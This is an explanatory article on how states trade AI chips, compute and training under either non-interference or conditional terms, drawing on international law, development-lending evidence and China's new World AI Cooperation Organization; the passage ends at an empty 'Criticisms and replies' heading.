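# Non-interference and conditional engagement in international AI safety cooperation and compute sharing

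## What non-interference and conditional engagement mean

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) includes joint work on the safety of AI systems and sharing the chips and models behind them. Governments approach it in two ways. Under non-interference, each state keeps control of its own AI policy and receives help without demands on that policy. Under conditional engagement, a state receives help only if it accepts certain terms, such as an inspection, a test before release or a promise about third countries.

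Suppose a government wants a national AI data centre but has no chips of its own. One supplier will sell it twenty thousand advanced chips if inspectors may visit the site and count them. Another has no such chips to spare, but will train several hundred officials and engineers and give the government capable models for free, without any inspections. The example is simplified, but both offers are close to current practice. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes Chinese workshops, seminars and cooperation centres for developing countries, and a United States campaign to have the world build on American chips and software.

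The government in the example gives something up either way. If it takes the chips, it lets foreigners into the building. If it takes the training and the models, it goes without the hardware and may also accept restrictions that nobody listed as conditions. For example, Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever anyone runs it.

### Non-interference in law

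Diplomats usually speak of non-interference, while lawyers usually speak of non-intervention, which is a narrower concept. The legal concept starts from Article 2 of the United Nations Charter. Paragraph 1 sets out the principle of sovereign equality, which gives every member the same legal standing regardless of size. Paragraph 7 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Because paragraph 7 restrains only the UN, a government cannot properly cite it against another government.

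The duty of non-interference between states comes from customary law, meaning rules that bind because states follow them and accept them as binding. Its best-known statement is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). Under the Declaration, no state may intervene in the internal or external affairs of another "for any reason whatever", and every state may choose its own political, economic, social and cultural systems. States also may not use economic or political measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights and yielding advantages. A government that cannot get chips until it rewrites its AI law could reasonably cite this rule. The Declaration also sets out a duty to cooperate across differences of political system, including in science and technology. It therefore offers credible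 support for technical cooperation that leaves domestic policy alone.

The Assembly left "coerce" undefined. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, had to interpret the word in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, a rebel force at war with the Nicaraguan government. The judges said that an intervention is unlawful if it bears on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion, which they called "the very essence" of the wrong. They held by twelve votes to three that US support for the contras breached the rule against intervention.

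Nicaragua had also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, declared a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The Court rejected the argument in one sentence, saying it was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach of the customary principle. Elsewhere in the judgment, it stated the general rule that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation binds it.

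The Court found that a general US embargo on Nicaragua was not unlawful intervention, so a refusal to sell one class of chip would usually not count either, even if the target calls it intervention. But the Court gave almost no reasons and considered only the measures before it, so an explicit demand that a state change its domestic law, backed by harsher pressure, might be judged differently. Withholding trade can also breach a treaty. The same embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which was still in force because ending it required a year's notice and the United States gave notice only on the day it declared the embargo. The United States could not rely on the treaty's exception for essential security interests, because the judges required that the embargo be "necessary" and saw no evidence that it was. A state that has a trade agreement with its customer should therefore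 check the agreement's security exception before withholding anything.

Two lesser-known passages of the judgment are relevant to inspections. The Court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself by agreement on a question of domestic policy, even one as sensitive as free elections. It also said that international law limits the level of a state's armaments only through rules which that state has accepted. By analogy, a state that agrees to inspections of its data centres is exercising its sovereignty, and it has no duty to accept inspections without such an agreement.

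The political use of the principle goes further than the law as the Court stated it in 1986. Huang reports in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that China's 2023 initiative on AI governance criticized "unilateral coercive measures". The Court would probably have allowed many such measures. In AI diplomacy, then, non-interference means cooperation on AI that makes no demands on a member's own AI policy.

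### Conditional engagement and its three kinds of condition

Conditional engagement is cooperation in which access, membership or supply depends on the other side accepting stated terms and then keeping them. A supplier that has nothing to withhold or withdraw can only make requests. The Nicaragua case contains an early example. The 1979 American law that authorised aid to Nicaragua made its continuation depend on how the President viewed Nicaragua's conduct. The International Court of Justice noted this condition and added that Nicaragua must have known about it.

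A security condition limits who may receive or use a technology. The standard example is a ban on passing chips to a third country. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI, shows why suppliers want such bans. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power for AI. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling likely occurred, but its scale is very uncertain.

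A safety condition is a requirement about how developers build, test or deploy AI. For example, a supplier might rent out a large group of chips only to developers who, before releasing each new model, let an outside body test whether it can help with weapons or hacking.

Political or commercial conditions require the buyer to do something unrelated to the technology's risk, such as investing in the supplier's economy or keeping its distance from the supplier's rivals. Governments state such interests openly. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan saying at the 2026 New Delhi summit that the United States wants the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips upwards. Such an interest becomes a condition once a government makes sales depend on it.

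In practice, a term can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, if the supplier requires that one of its own companies run the buyer's data centre, smuggling gets harder and the company earns a fee. A rough way to sort such a term is to ask whether the supplier would still want it if its own firms gained nothing.

These conditions differ under the Nicaragua test. A ban on transferring chips to others affects little beyond the chips themselves, while a requirement to test before release affects domestic regulation. A demand to break with a rival concerns foreign policy, which the Court named among the matters that a state decides freely. The buyer's strongest legal complaint is therefore against that demand, but it would still have to show coercion for any of the conditions to be unlawful.

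### Why compute gives leverage

Terms only work if the supplier has something that the buyer cannot easily get elsewhere. In AI that is mostly compute, the processing power used to train and run models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. This takes trillions of multiplications and additions, which AI chips do in parallel.

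An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip almost 8,000 years. Twenty thousand chips, the order in the opening example, would finish in under five months. Inspectors count chips because the count gives a fair idea of what a buyer could train.

Even a state with a good stock of chips depends on new deliveries, because demand for computing power and its supply are both growing quickly. The compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate,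 the chips sold in one year would have about one and a half times the computing power of all those sold in earlier years combined.

Few firms can make that delivery. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips. Its factories need machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced ones, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026).

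Four American designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a newcomer with a good design would face a long wait. An analyst told Axios that a firm starting on a design now will not see a chip for three years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A handful of governments can therefore attach terms to most of the world's supply of AI compute.

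Large AI data centres, like the firms that use them, are found in few countries. Deloitte, citing the Oxford Internet Institute, counts 34 countries that host any public AI compute, 24 of which have the kind suited to training. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) counted 32 countries with AI data centres in June 2025, so the number has changed little. The compute itself is far more concentrated. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 count, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Poorer countries also have almost none of the older kind of supercomputer. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that high-income countries have 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 machines.

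### Owning, renting and remote access

A country without chips can still use AI. Most frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable models, rent their chips rather than own them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A user who needs only a model's answers can send it requests over the internet without renting chips, while the developer keeps the weights. The form of access largely determines what the supplier can do afterwards.

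| Form of access | What the user holds | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The hardware | Inspect, if the sale terms allow it; refuse further deliveries |
| Renting compute | A contract for time on someone else's chips | Check who the customer is, cap the scale of use, end the service |
| Calling a model remotely | An account | Refuse requests, keep records, close the account |
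| Downloading an open-weight model | A copy of the weights | Almost nothing |

A provider that rents out compute can enforce a condition on its use within minutes. A chip seller needs inspectors, who need permission to enter the buyer's facilities. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do little more than trust users to follow its conditions.

Governments that want influence over AI therefore want the computing done on their own soil, where, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out, they can more easily enforce their rules. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes the territory where the compute is located, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre and the nationality of the firm that supplied the chips. A country can host a data centre that a foreign company owns and that runs on foreign chips. In *How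 Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building at home does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run the site. The owner's government may have as much control over such a data centre as the host government does.

### Five questions for every arrangement

Asking the same five questions about each arrangement is a better way to tell which approach it follows than relying on its name or launch speech, which rarely make this clear.

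1. What is offered? It may be chips, rented compute, access to a model, training, money or a vote in an organisation.
2. On what condition? The answer includes the kind of condition, and sometimes it is "none".
3. Who checks? The supplier may do it, or an international body, or the member may simply report on itself.
4. What follows a breach? A supplier can end a rental at once, but it cannot easily take back chips that it has sold.
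5. Who accepted? Refusals count here as well as signatures.

In the opening example, the first supplier offers chips on a security condition, and its inspectors check compliance. A breach would presumably end further deliveries, but the chips already on site would stay there. The second supplier offers training and weights on no stated condition, so there is nothing to check or breach. The government's choice depends on how badly it needs the chips and who else would sell them.

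## The arguments for each approach and how a state chooses between them

Governments' views on conditions tend to follow their position in the market. China is short of advanced chips and has made the fullest public case against attaching conditions to AI. The United States, whose firms design most of those chips, sets conditions for foreign buyers but objects to proposed international rules for American AI. Self-interest does not make either argument wrong, and a smaller state choosing between suppliers needs to know how strong each argument is.

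### The case for non-interference

The main statement of the case for non-interference is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which Xi Jinping announced two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. It starts from the principle that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also holds that suppliers should respect their customers' sovereignty and obey their laws, and that no group of states should form an exclusive club to hold others back. The argument is strongest for a poor country. If AI improves farming and medicine, a government that cannot get it loses those gains under rules it had no part in writing. But a right to develop AI does not oblige anyone to supply the chips, and the Initiative places no such duty on any state.

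China also argues that a few rich states write the rules to suit themselves. In July 2023 its ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Zhang meant the American restrictions on chips, as Huang explains.

The World Bank's record gives developing countries other grounds for suspicion. Its loans have carried detailed policy conditions since the early 1980s, and Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, reviews several studies of how the Bank used them. Kilby found that borrowers who broke their conditions received less money only if they were not political allies of the United States. Bresslein and Schmaljohann found that Germany used its influence to add conditions that opened borrowers' markets, while the United States asked for fewer of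 them to protect its own trade. A government that knows this history could reasonably suspect that a security condition on chips also serves the selling country's firms, especially when American officials say openly that they want the world to run on American technology. The security concern can still be valid, since a ban on resale can protect both an army and a chipmaker's market.

Undemanding rules also attract more members. The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and for more developing countries to take part. Huang, who is wary of Beijing's motives, accepts part of this argument. He warns that a fragmented system could fail later, as AI capabilities spread to countries that had no say in it. Countries clearly want the broad version. In 2024, according to Basu, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus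 a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, turned the principles into a thirteen-point programme. It proposes help with data centres, joint laboratories and training, so that developing countries can build AI "in line with their national conditions". Its point on safety covers risk assessments, a testing system and shared emergency response. But the plan is a non-binding call to action, with no inspections and no consequences for states that do not act. It also seeks an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and does not define "sensitive", so even under this approach a supplier could withhold a technology on security grounds. In July 2026 several Chinese government departments issued a further plan, whose eight areas include access to computing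 power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

China has been a more demanding lender than these documents suggest. Maroof (2020) notes in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* that Chinese aid often requires that Chinese firms do the work. Carnegie's *Conditionality in China's Aid Model* (2012) describes a harsher example from 2009, when China cut off energy funds to Indonesia, which had been reluctant to buy Chinese aircraft. That condition was commercial and appeared in no loan agreement. A government that prefers a Chinese offer because it has no stated conditions should ask what China might expect it to buy later.

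Basu finds that developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider programme, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards. They want access, preferably from several suppliers.

### The case for conditions

Non-interference suits matters that stay inside one country, but the effects of advanced AI often cross borders. Huang mentions propaganda campaigns and the design of new biochemical agents as harms that could spread quickly across borders. If a developer doesn't test whether its model can help people make pathogens, it saves the cost of the test, while people in other countries bear much of the risk. Their governments therefore have a legitimate interest in how that developer works. The 2023 Initiative partly acknowledges this, since it calls for testing based on level of risk, AI that stays under human control, and cooperation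 against terrorist misuse. The two camps disagree about whether one state may make another do these things.

Advocates of conditions also distrust promises that nobody checks. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang points out that this would have banned China's own practices, but China risked little by signing because no one was going to inspect. Conditions can be just as empty if the supplier doesn't enforce them. Hernandez reports that Svensson studied about 200 World Bank adjustment programmes and found that the Bank's payments did not depend on whether borrowers carried out the reforms they had promised. The case for conditions therefore depends on inspection and a believable threat to stop supplying.

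Access is the main inducement suppliers have. No world authority can fine a government for unsafe AI, and few states would accept intrusive checks without something in return. Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem and traded civilian technology for inspections. Huang wants Western states to offer developing countries "equitable, safe, and structured access" to AI because he thinks those countries will not support strict rules otherwise.

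The weakness of conditional engagement is that a government with leverage is unlikely to use it only for safety. It will be tempted to add demands about investment or its own rivals, which make the deal worse for the buyer without making any model safer. If the buyer then goes elsewhere, the supplier loses both the sale and the inspections.

### The United States on both sides

The Trump administration relies on non-interference when the subject is American AI, but foreign buyers of American chips have to accept American terms. It rejects international rules as "globalist regulation". According to Basu, Vice President JD Vance made clear in Paris in February 2025 that the priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety got in the way. The administration's AI Action Plan says little about diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At the start of 2026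 the United States also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which worked on digital rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helped states build cyber skills.

This position is defensible as trade policy but not as safety policy. The United States is not obliged to supply chips to anyone, so it may attach conditions when it does, and no other state has a comparable claim on what American firms do at home. This fits the International Court of Justice's view that a state may usually stop trading with another. But if dangerous capabilities justify inspecting a foreign data centre, they also justify inspecting the much larger ones in the United States.

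China has the opposite problem, condemning "unilateral coercive measures" when it needs chips but using its own loans to promote aircraft sales. A government argues for conditions when it has something to withhold and for sovereignty when it needs something from the other side. A third state would be unwise to rely on either government keeping to its principle if the market changed.

### When a state accepts conditions

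A buyer can set the principles aside and compare its options. Let B be the value of access to it, C the cost of the conditions, and O the value of its outside option, the best alternative if it refuses. It accepts when

B − C > O

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values access at 10 and the conditions reduce that value by 4, leaving 6. If the outside option is worth 3, the state accepts. If a rival supplier improves its offer to 7, the state refuses, and it will come back only if the first supplier eases its conditions so that they reduce the value of access by less than 3.

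Rearranged, the condition is C < B − O. The most a supplier can demand is the gap between its offer and the next best one, which is 7 in the first case and 3 in the second. The supplier can widen the gap by offering more or by making the alternative worse, for example by persuading other suppliers to impose the same terms.

Egypt faced this kind of choice after the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in 2011. It had agreed a $3 billion loan with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, on condition that it made its public finances more transparent and targeted its subsidies better. It rejected the loan and took an unconditional $1 billion grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, as Hernandez recounts. Egypt would have had to repay the loan, so B was well below $3 billion, but the government was evidently very reluctant to accept those terms.

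The inequality assumes that the state must pick one offer, but often it can take both. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo was negotiating a $9.2 billion deal that gave Chinese companies mining rights in exchange for infrastructure. Signing would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. The country cut the Chinese loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining assets as collateral, which met the terms for relief. If two offers are fully compatible, the state keeps O either way and accepts the conditional offer whenever B is greater than C. With the numbers above, it would get 13 from both offers and 7 from the rival's alone. If a supplier insisted on exclusivity, the state would refuse the conditional offer. In AI the offers are often compatible, because a country can run Chinese models and send engineers to Chinese courses while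 it buys American chips.

A state that accepts the terms may still break them. Let p be the chance that the supplier detects a breach and cuts off access. A state that keeps the terms gets B − C. A state that breaks them gets B if it escapes notice and O if it does not, so it keeps them only when p(B − O) > C. In the first example, the supplier must catch more than 57 per cent of breaches. If the outside option rises from 3 to 5, the state still signs, because B − C is 6, but the supplier now has to catch more than 80 per cent. A moderately better outside option can therefore make states less likely to comply without changing which states sign.

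### Many states or few

An agreement that asks more of its members usually gets fewer of them. In the classic treatment of this tradeoff, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties ask for little. They were replying to scholars who had observed the same high compliance and concluded that enforcement matters little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs heavier punishment to hold.

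The compliance condition above gives the same result. With B at 10 and O at 3, the supplier needs to catch about 14 per cent of breaches if the burden of complying with the terms is 1, and about 86 per cent if it is 6. Signatories to an AI declaration may have a perfect compliance record only because they had nothing to change.

Whether a wide agreement achieves more than a smaller one with deeper changes depends on whether the changes are added up by state or weighted by the share of the world's AI compute that the terms cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 states in the wide agreement, including China but not the United States, each make one unit of real change, while each state in the smaller group makes five. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, so the wide agreement covers at most 28 per cent.

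| Agreement | States that accept the terms | Change per state | Share of compute covered | Total by state | Total by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and shallow | 100 | 1 | 28% at most | 100 | 0.28 at most |
| Narrow and deep, with the United States under the same terms | 10 | 5 | 72% at least | 50 | 3.6 at least |
| Narrow and deep, with terms for buyers only | 9 | 5 | 5% | 45 | 0.25 |

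The wide agreement comes out ahead by two to one when measured by number of states, but the narrow one comes out ahead by more than ten to one when measured by compute, provided the United States accepts the terms itself. If the United States only imposes them on nine buyers, the narrow agreement covers so little compute that it does no better than the wide one. Much of the usual case for small, strict agreements assumes that the rules bind the largest developers.

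Weighting states by their compute makes sense when the concern is training the most capable models. The number of states matters more for the misuse of open-weight models, which someone can run on modest hardware in a country with no large data centre. An agreement with many members might also adopt stricter terms over time, and the 2023 Initiative calls for a "gradual approach". But states that joined because the terms were light can block stricter ones wherever decisions need consensus.

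### Evidence from development lending

If the inequality is right, a state with a better outside option should get lighter terms. Development lending can test this, because China finances many of the same governments as the World Bank and asks for few policy reforms. In the best-known case, the IMF and the World Bank offered Angola money for reconstruction after its civil war ended in 2002, on the condition that Angola open its markets, become more transparent and stop pledging oil for short-term loans. Angola accepted China's offer of a $2 billion loan, backed by oil and repayable over 17 years.

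To look for a general pattern, Hernandez compared the number of conditions per World Bank project in 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid that China and other donors had committed the year before. His model controls for debt, growth, democracy, votes at the UN, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affected all of them in a given year. The last control matters because the average fell from 36.5 conditions per project in 1988 to 7.6 in 2013, partly for reasons inside the Bank.

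Hernandez found that when Chinese aid to a country rose by one log point, or about 2.7 times, the World Bank attached 16 per cent fewer conditions the next year. A country that would have faced 20 conditions would face about 17. The abstract of the journal version (Hernandez 2017) instead gives 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That would be a far larger effect, and it does not fit a model that measures aid in logarithms. Aid from established Western donors did not reduce the number of conditions, and where it had any effect, the number rose.

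The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The effect was not statistically significant in one version of the model with fewer control variables. It appeared only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain better. His figures for Chinese aid come from media reports and begin in 2000. He also had to count every condition equally, so a demand to publish a report counts as much as a demand to privatise an industry.

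Later studies partly support this finding. Maroof extended the analysis to 132 countries and separated the Bank's binding conditions from its non-binding benchmarks. African countries that received more Chinese aid had fewer binding conditions, but she found no significant link in other regions. McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, cites work by Clark and Dolan that found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the Bank's terms were. She suggests that an alternative lender helps a borrower only if the Bank believes the borrower could turn to it. Pakistan, with 280 Chinese projects by 2017 and a UN voting record close to China's, could plausibly threaten to turn to Beijing, while Argentina, with 67 projects and a voting record further from China's, could not.

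In McLean's data on 807 World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017, borrowers closer to China accepted fewer conditions overall. The difference was marked for conditions requiring reforms of public administration, which can threaten an authoritarian government. A borrower one standard deviation further from China in its UN votes accepted about one more of these conditions, and projects with any had two on average. It seems that states with a credible alternative use it first to resist terms that could threaten their leaders' hold on power. If so, a chip supplier might find it easier to keep a requirement for testing before release than a demand about foreign policy.

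Watkins (2022), in *Undermining conditionality?*, studied 42 sub-Saharan African countries from 2000 to 2014 and found that those with more Chinese finance were less likely to comply with the World Bank project agreements they had signed, as the compliance condition predicts. Watkins adds that donors competing with China find it harder to threaten punishment convincingly, which would also lower p.

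Loans differ from chips in ways that affect each term of the inequality. A dollar lent by China buys as much cement as one lent by the World Bank, but no rival can yet replace Nvidia's chips at scale, so a chip supplier should have more room to set conditions than the Bank has. A model supplier should have less, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model without accepting an inspection. The Bank also exists to lend and has reason to keep its borrowers, whereas a government may be content not to sell. If the Bank drops a condition to keep a borrower, most of the consequences stay in the borrowing country, but if a chip supplier drops a safety test to keep a customer, people in countries outside the deal may bear them.

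## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's attempt to build an institution on the principle of non-interference. Twenty-nine states, most of them developing countries, founded it by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. It promises members training and technical help, apparently without asking them to let anyone review their AI policies or inspect their data centres.

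### From proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to make AI development and governance more open and equitable, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said any willing government could join and that the first task would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

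Xi Jinping took up the plan at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ma had put guidelines first, but by then the emphasis had shifted to training and joint research, which come first in the list of priorities that accompanied the treaty. The shift probably made it easier to recruit members, because help is easier to agree on than rules.

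Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The fullest list of signatories is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

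| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
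| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Other, less complete accounts agree with SESEC's list. The Foreign Ministry names China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relies on Reuters, adds Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders and twelve Asian ones, which matches SESEC's list if Russia is counted separately. In November the Chinese government put the total at 38, one more than SESEC.

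A Chinese science exchange centre cited by SESEC estimated that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. Standard population figures put their share of the world's people at about two fifths, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. The members' share of AI compute is much smaller, since the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are outside WAICO. Any rules WAICO writes would therefore apply to many users of AI but few of the data centres that train frontier models.

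### The founding agreement

The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it belongs to its member states and is not a UN agency. The Foreign Ministry says WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to SESEC's summary, the organisation also respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Chinese diplomats use "civilizational diversity" to mean that countries need not share one set of political values. A member could cite either principle to oppose a proposal to judge its surveillance or censorship.

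Any state can join the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to SESEC. The agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council may create working groups and admit non-members and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. A cautious government could therefore ask for observer status before deciding whether to join.

Neither the Foreign Ministry nor SESEC describes how the Council votes or who pays for the Secretariat. If each state has one vote and a simple majority decides, the smaller members could outvote China. If the Council works by consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Dominica. Under either rule, a secretariat that depends on one government for money will hesitate to displease it.

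The two accounts do not cover withdrawal either. If a treaty has no clause on leaving, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a member to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and requires a year's notice. States have usually been able to leave international organisations, so a member could probably leave WAICO.

A treaty that requires ratification does not bind a state that has only signed it, though the state must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The states that signed in July immediately called themselves founding members, although at least two still had formal steps to complete at home. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify,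 according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Russia followed later that month, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original and records who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk reported that the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the decree and may have confused the two. Entry into force so soon after the first ratification would mean that the treaty needs very few ratifications.

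### What members must do

The published summaries describe no duty on members to test AI models before release, report incidents or admit inspectors. Safety is among the organisation's aims, which according to SESEC include reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". These aims commit the organisation to work on safety but do not specify what a member must do about a dangerous model. If a developer in a member state released a model that helped people make pathogens, that state's government would not have broken any of the published terms.

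A summary could easily leave out a duty to submit an annual report, but it would probably mention inspections. They would have been the main news of the signing, and 29 governments, including Russia and Pakistan, are unlikely to have accepted them without comment.

The RCC lists one function, harmonising technical standards, that could later become a demand. Such standards can be almost purely practical, such as a common format that lets a hospital in Kenya use software written in Kazakhstan, but they can also specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Council could set up a working group on testing without changing the treaty, but a testing standard would constrain members only if they agreed to apply it.

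WAICO offers training, joint research and introductions to suppliers. States must join to receive these, but no published term covers their AI policy, so WAICO has no policy commitments to verify or enforce. Thirty-eight states, including China and Russia, have accepted these terms. Any state may join, so the United States and the European Union appear to have stayed out by choice.

This is cooperation without conditions. It is also a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because members can meet its known terms without changing what they already do.

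### Offers and deliveries

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the signing. According to Caixin Global, he pledged that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over the next five years. It would also set up centres for applying AI with six groups of states: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. He also pledged that China would install Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

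The training pledge comes to a thousand places a year. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could noticeably help a small ministry in Lesotho or Dominica, but it would make little difference to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. China offered the places to developing countries in general, so the number per member could be lower.

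Xi made these offers on behalf of China, so WAICO should be assessed separately from them. Several of the groups due to get a centre include states that have not joined WAICO. Thailand, for example, belongs to ASEAN, and its prime minister spoke at the conference, but it is not on SESEC's list. A government might therefore get much of what China is offering without signing the treaty. Nothing published suggests that WAICO could make China honour its offers if China's priorities changed.

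WAICO's programme has three parts, according to SESEC. It will build skills through training, exchanges and joint research. It will match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage shared open-source projects. It will also support the UN's goals on development and digital cooperation. The matching service has a commercial side, since China has more AI firms to introduce than any other member. A hospital that asks for help with medical scans may well end up with a Chinese supplier, though it would be free to refuse.

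Caixin Global's summary contains no pledge of chips, computing time or access to closed models. At the conference, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, and Guterres called for affordable computing. WAICO's priorities include making AI technologies and services more accessible, but with no quantity or supplier specified. China is itself short of advanced chips, so it has little to give. It can offer open-weight models, but anyone can download those whether or not their government has joined WAICO.

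The steps reported since July are mostly legal. Eight states signed the agreement, China ratified it and Russia accepted it. Guo said on 9 November that China would work to bring the organisation into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. In its account of his remarks, Yicai did not report how many people had been trained or that any centre had opened. At the launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed hosting a regional office for Central Asia and building a "digital bridge" to China. Four months is a short time for a new organisation, so the lack of reported results is little evidence yet of whether China will keep its word.

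### Criticisms and replies

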